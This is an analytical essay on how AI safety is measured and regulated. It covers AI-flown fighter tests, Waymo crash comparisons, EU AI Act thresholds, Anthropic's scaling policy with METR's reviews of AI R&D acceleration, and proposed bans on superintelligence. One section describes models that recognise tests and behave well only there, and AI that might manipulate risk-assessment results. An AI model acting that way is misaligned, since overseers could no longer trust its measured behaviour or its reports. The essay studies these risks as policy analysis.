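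American tests of an AI-controlled fighter show both the value of simulation and the difficulty of counting trials. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, reported in 2024 that AI had flown a modified F-16 on 21 test flights, some of them mock dogfights against a fighter with a human pilot. The engineers had trained the AI in simulators first, and the safety pilots on board did not have to take over during the dogfights. Even 21 flights without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 13 per cent per flight. The flights also did not all test the same version of the software, because the engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of it during the programme.

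The June 2026 memorandum ordered an AI test range and standard methods for testing AI in national security. Officials had 120 days to submit the methods for internal review, with publication "where appropriate". Common methods would at least make it harder for each programme to define failure in its own favour.

### Measuring cars in use

Driverless cars face many of the same technical problems as autonomous weapons. They have to recognise people in fog, their software changes often, and test tracks cannot reproduce every street. But once a regulator lets the cars operate on public roads, companies can measure how well they perform there.

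Waymo, the American robotaxi company, gives more than half a million rides a week. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that, in the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, Waymo's cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

Human crash rates vary with the place and type of road, so a comparison with Waymo's cars has to account for both. Waymo's researchers explained their method in an earlier paper covering 56.7 million miles (Kusano and colleagues, 2025). They used police records of crashes involving ordinary passenger vehicles in the same cities, left out freeways, and gave more weight to the areas where Waymo drove most. They also increased the number of human crashes to allow for those that drivers never reported to the police.

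That last adjustment is reasonable but favours Waymo. If a third of human injury crashes go unreported and the latest analysis corrects for this, removing the correction would reduce Waymo's advantage from 82 to about 73 per cent. The human crash rate would have to be overstated more than fivefold to eliminate the advantage. The company has an obvious interest in the result, but an error that large is unlikely.

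Chance is an even less plausible explanation. If, for illustration, comparable human drivers had four injury crashes per million miles, they would have had about 1,080 over the same distance, and Waymo's cars would have had about 194. The evidence on deaths is weaker because they are much rarer. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher than that of American drivers. Waymo's cars have only just driven far enough to make such a comparison possible.

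The average also did not show whether the cars were safe on freeways. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from them after several entered a section closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and no cars collided, so these events would not appear in its figures for injury crashes. Like the drone's mistakes in the foggy forest, these failures happened in unusual conditions.

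California restricted the cars where they had performed badly and let them continue on city streets, without needing to prove that they had exceeded a failure rate. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, and one of the faults had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

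### What California has that Geneva lacks

Regulators can act in this way partly because the federal government has required companies since 2021 to report crashes involving automated driving systems. Outsiders can compare these reports with the number of miles driven. In Kuwait, by contrast, investigators could not establish how many mines American forces had fired.

A robotaxi company is also easy to identify and wants to keep operating. In October 2023 California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a competitor of Waymo, after one of its cars hit a pedestrian and dragged her along the road. The state also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise needed the permits to run its driverless cars there, so it could not dispute the evidence and ignore the decision. No international body issues permits for weapons, and the American armed forces buy, test, approve and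 use their own.

Cars also produce evidence continuously, whereas an army may store a weapon for ten years and then use thousands in a month. Drones in Ukraine are a partial exception, because CSIS estimates that they carry out about 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides. CSIS recommends analysing missions systematically afterwards to find out where autonomous systems fail. An army that did this honestly could learn much more about its drones than it could from any test range.

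The army would still have trouble recording the failures. When a robotaxi hits someone, the car and its data usually survive, and the police can interview witnesses. An attack drone destroys itself and its recorder, often in enemy-held territory. Kelly's bill would require weapons to keep records of how they selected their targets "to the maximum extent practicable". A drone could transmit these records before impact, unless the enemy was jamming its radio link. But jamming is one of the main reasons for letting a drone attack by itself, so the army may have no record of many of the attacks it most needs to check.

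## Capability thresholds and proposed bans for general AI, 2023–2026

A general-purpose AI model can write software, answer questions about viruses and handle an office's paperwork, so no single failure rate can describe its safety. Since 2023 lawmakers and AI companies have instead set thresholds at which extra duties apply to a model. Other people want governments to ban some kinds of AI.

### Compute, ability and performance in use

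| What the threshold measures | Main example | Who measures it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation used in training | The EU's limit of 10<sup>25</sup> operations | The developer | Duties to test the model, reduce risks and report incidents |
| Ability | Company policies on biological weapons and automated research | The developer, sometimes with outside evaluators | Safeguards that the developer has chosen for itself |
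| Performance in a given use | The EU's accuracy and robustness duties for high-risk systems | The provider, in most cases | A system that falls short may not be sold in the EU |

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Engineers commonly estimate this number as

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

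where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which is just under the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens it needs 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> and is over it.

The Act does not ban models for the amount of computation used to train them, but the developer of a model above the threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The developer may argue that the model is harmless. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. From August 2026, the Commission can fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

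Developers can calculate compute before training starts, and a large training run is hard to hide. Ten thousand chips that each perform 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second would need about 29 days to reach the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. But compute is a poor measure of danger, because training methods keep improving. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, gives a threefold yearly gain in efficiency as an example in its safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). At that pace, a result that took 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 2023 would take about 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> in 2026, far below the threshold. The Commission can change the threshold, but someone has to notice when it is out of date.

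The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems cover software used in areas such as hiring, credit scoring and border control. These systems must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and the provider must state the accuracy in the instructions. This performance standard is loose because the Act gives no figure. Testers can count errors in a narrow task like sorting job applications, but "general ability" has no obvious unit. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for those built into products such as machinery, partly because the technical standards weren't ready.

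The EU AI Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its accuracy requirements therefore cover software that rejects job applicants but not software used only to pick targets for military drones. A general-purpose model sold to both the public and armies is not exempt.

### Two thresholds for biological weapons

Anthropic's policy sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of a few hundred world-leading specialists to develop a novel weapon with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19.

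Testing either ability directly would mean building the weapon, so researchers have to use harmless substitutes. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. This is some of the best evidence of its kind, but the mid-2025 models were already old when the results appeared in February 2026. A careful trial with people can easily take longer than a company takes to release a better model.

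Developers therefore often have to act without a clear test result. Anthropic first applied its stricter safeguards in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the company treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November, it judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

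### When does AI speed up AI?

Anthropic also has a threshold for AI that automates AI research. If models greatly accelerate the development of better models, every other danger could arrive before anyone has prepared for it. The company considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. It also considers it met if there is "dramatic acceleration", which has several conditions:

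- Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI.
- The rate must also be double the fastest that the company has sustained without such help, over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
- Continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

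Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much computation and a threefold gain in efficiency, for a ninefold improvement. A year at double speed brings an 81-fold (9 × 9) improvement, and a year at *s* times the normal speed brings a 9<sup>*s*</sup>-fold improvement.

The company had trouble applying an earlier version of this threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but acknowledged that ruling this out required more subjective assessments than it would like. One of its sources was a survey of its own staff. METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence. It considered the company's evidence inadequate.

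Task-based tests have become less informative as models pass them. In June METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR thought the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on trends and on information from Anthropic. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that abilities relevant to AI research and development were also getting harder to measure.

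In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but considered an overall factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

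A factor of 1.97 is practically the same as two. In the policy's example, it would mean a 76-fold improvement in a year instead of an 81-fold one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR's separate estimate for October 2026 was also about two, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. In the same example, that range runs from a 17-fold to a 729-fold improvement. METR also compared the recent pace with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, when AI may already have been helping, while the policy requires a comparison with progress without significant AI help. So even a precise estimate of METR's factor would not have settled whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold.

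### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic announced its decision in a document for investors, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 10 November for a public share offering worth about $58–64 billion. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) compared three versions of the relevant passage. In the first, from 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that this had already happened. In the third version, it stated that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

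In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic tentatively judged that this model had not met the threshold. The statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading. But the filing doesn't specify the future models, how much acceleration the company expects or when. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Companies that mislead investors can be sued, which may explain why the wording changed twice in 15 days.

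A threshold based on expectations can warn a company earlier than benchmark results, which come only after the research behind an acceleration is finished. But outsiders can check a forecast only if they can see the evidence for it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Zinner, the redacted material included the forecasts for future models. Anthropic's reason was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". That is plausible, but it implies that the public will see less of the evidence as the acceleration becomes more dangerous.

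METR still had far more access than any outsider has had to an army's mine tests, and it could publish its main conclusions. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of a lighter review in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions.

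### What the company has to do now

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* as it stood in 2025, the company could deploy a model that had passed a capability threshold only after putting the required safeguards in place. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause if its models advanced faster than its safety measures. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". A personal post defending the rewrite, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the company could always revise its commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones.

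The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. At the acceleration threshold, the company plans to keep logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for threats, including suspicious behaviour by its own staff and models. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and risk reports with outside review. The industry recommendations, which Anthropic does not promise to meet on its own, are stricter. They would require companies to make a strong argument that not even spies from a leading state or their own chief executives could use their models to cause a catastrophe.

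In its policy, Anthropic promises to delay development if it has a clear lead, or if all its competitors with comparable models have strong safety measures. Neither condition covers the case that worries people most, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. In that case, the company would "strongly consider" pausing but isn't obliged to.

It is unclear when Anthropic's policy requires an outside review. The policy requires one if a risk report is heavily redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the acceleration threshold. Anthropic has now met the threshold as a company but has not said that any particular model crosses it. The July version of the policy was still in force in early December (Anthropic, 2026).

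Other developers have made similar exceptions. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it says so publicly and the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. A 2025 California law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. But the developers choose the thresholds and may change them if they publish their reasons. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight at the White House in September 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

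### Two ways a test can mislead

Researchers exposed Volkswagen's cheating software by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads with portable instruments. They could do this because anybody could obtain the cars. Outsiders can also test an AI model once a company has released it, but companies often use their most capable models internally first.

An AI developer can tune a product to a test without writing any special software. If it trains a hiring system on cases very similar to those in an accuracy test, the system's score will rise more than its performance on real applicants. With dangerous abilities the incentive is reversed, because a low score lets the company carry on, and it can get one by not trying very hard to draw out what the model can do. When Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy in 2024, it admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for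 drawing out a model's abilities. It had also finished one round of tests three days late and had not designed the tests in one area to establish the required safety margin. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it deserves some credit for publishing them.

A model may also show signs of recognising a test and behave differently as a result. This can happen without anyone programming it, so the developer may not know how often it does. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

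Suppose a model behaves dangerously in 1 per cent of the relevant situations but recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves well in those. The measured rate will be 0.1 per cent. Running ten times as many tests of the same kind would make that figure more precise but would not correct the error. Testers can instead make the tests more realistic, study the model's internal workings, or monitor it in ordinary use, which is the closest equivalent to a road test.

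The evidence becomes harder to trust if AI helps produce it. Anthropic warns in its policy that models may one day do much of the research behind risk assessments while being capable of manipulating the results. The August report includes Claude's review of one of its risk assessments, which may catch mistakes but can hardly count as independent.

### What the bans would prohibit

The AI Act has prohibited eight practices since February 2025. They include social scoring, indiscriminately scraping facial images from the internet to build recognition databases, and inferring people's emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons. The maximum fine is 7 per cent of worldwide turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher.

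Some of these bans are easy to apply. An inspector who finds that a call centre uses software to detect its workers' emotions doesn't need to test the software's accuracy. The ban on manipulative techniques requires more judgement. It applies only if the techniques distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, so an authority must investigate the effects as well as the software.

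The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 prominent people supported in September 2025, asked governments to agree on international prohibitions by the end of 2026. Its suggestions included bans on giving AI control of nuclear weapons and on systems that can copy themselves without human approval, but it left the exact definitions to governments. A government could define the nuclear ban fairly easily but might never let anyone inspect its command centres. For the ban on self-copying, somebody would have to test whether systems have that capability.

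A statement organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025 proposed prohibiting the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Superintelligence here means AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The clearest evidence of a breach would be the finished system, and by then the ban would have failed. A government would therefore need to prohibit something that comes earlier and is easier to see.

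In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, proposed a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and monitor smaller ones. Groups of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common type of AI chip, would have to be in monitored facilities. At 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second each, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the cap. A violator would therefore need a much larger hidden data centre, which inspectors could look for by tracking chip sales and electricity use.

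This ban relies on a numerical limit, so it has the same weakness as the EU's threshold. If training efficiency triples every year, after two years a legal training run could achieve what takes 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations today. The draft therefore also restricts research that would make training more efficient. Such research would be much harder to police, because a few people with modest computers can do some of it, and inspectors would depend heavily on whistleblowers.

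Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that its benefits are too great to give up. He has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but his concern about other states is serious for any treaty that some of them refuse to sign. He proposes legislation that includes testing, outside evaluators working inside companies, and "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. If a speed limit depended on the rate of progress, regulators would have to measure that rate, but Anthropic and METR could not tell in the summer of 2026 whether it had doubled.

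### The five questions

| Rule | Can outsiders detect a breach? | Who has to prove what? | Does it limit the scale of use? | What does compliance cost? | Who can loosen it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU compute threshold | Often, from chips and electricity | The developer must show that a model above it is harmless | No | Testing and paperwork | The Commission |
| Company capability thresholds | Rarely, without internal data | The company judges its own case | No | Safeguards, and perhaps delay | The company |
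| EU accuracy duties | With access to the system and its results | The provider must show compliance before sale | No | Better data and more testing | EU lawmakers |
| EU prohibited practices | Often, from the system or its users | The authority must prove a breach | Yes, to zero | The whole product | EU lawmakers |
| Red lines | Depends on the line | Not settled | Yes, for each prohibited use | Small for some uses, large for others | The governments that agree on them |
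| Ban on superintelligence | Too late, unless it covers an earlier step | Developers must first win over scientists and the public | Yes, to zero | Possibly the most valuable technology ever built | Not settled |
| Draft treaty's compute cap | Yes for large data centres, hardly for research | Owners of chips must accept monitoring | It limits each training run | Most of the leading companies' current business | The treaty's members |

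The EU's bans on certain AI practices do well on most of the questions, partly because few companies depended on those practices. The ban on blinding lasers was easy for the same reason. A superintelligence ban would require the leading companies and states to give up something they want very badly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's first filing that automated AI research is its core business plan.

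None of the three kinds of threshold limits how many people use a model, just as a maximum failure rate does not limit how many mines an army lays. If safeguards block 99.9 per cent of 10,000 dangerous requests, ten will get through. If use of the model grows a hundredfold and the proportion of dangerous requests stays the same, 1,000 will get through. To keep the number at ten, the safeguards would have to block 99.999 per cent of dangerous requests.

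### Do thresholds adapt or slip?

Flexible thresholds allow developers to correct mistakes. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, would have required stricter safeguards once a model could survive and copy itself without human help. A year later, the company concluded that this ability, at the level it had specified, did not justify them. A fixed rule would have required them anyway. Thresholds also keep useful systems available. Claude Opus 5.5 remains available with filters against weapons work, whereas a ban on every model that could help a novice make a biological weapon would also take it away from vaccine researchers.

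Voluntary targets can also lead to real work. Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its biological safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders who look for them to earn rewards. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, an automated system met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. The company judged its own success, but against a clear comparison it had set in advance.

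Critics can also point to several changes Anthropic made to its own rules. In May 2025, eight days before it first activated its stricter safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around the filters, not from the few employees who could steal a model. In 2026 it dropped the pledge to pause and revised the acceleration threshold in February, April and July. Anthropic gave a reason for each change, and some of the reasons were good, but it judged them itself and benefits from looser rules.

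Anthropic's July revision shows how hard it is to distinguish adapting a threshold from weakening it. The revision clarified that the threshold would not be met if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. It took effect on 8 July, a week before the date on which METR thought the models had plausibly crossed the threshold. The timing looks suspicious, but Anthropic declared the threshold met under the revised wording in November, which it would have had little reason to do if it had changed the rule to avoid that result.

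Anthropic's board must approve any changes to the policy and must consult a trust set up to protect the company's public mission. No outsider can veto the changes. But the policy recommends that, across the industry, third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate.
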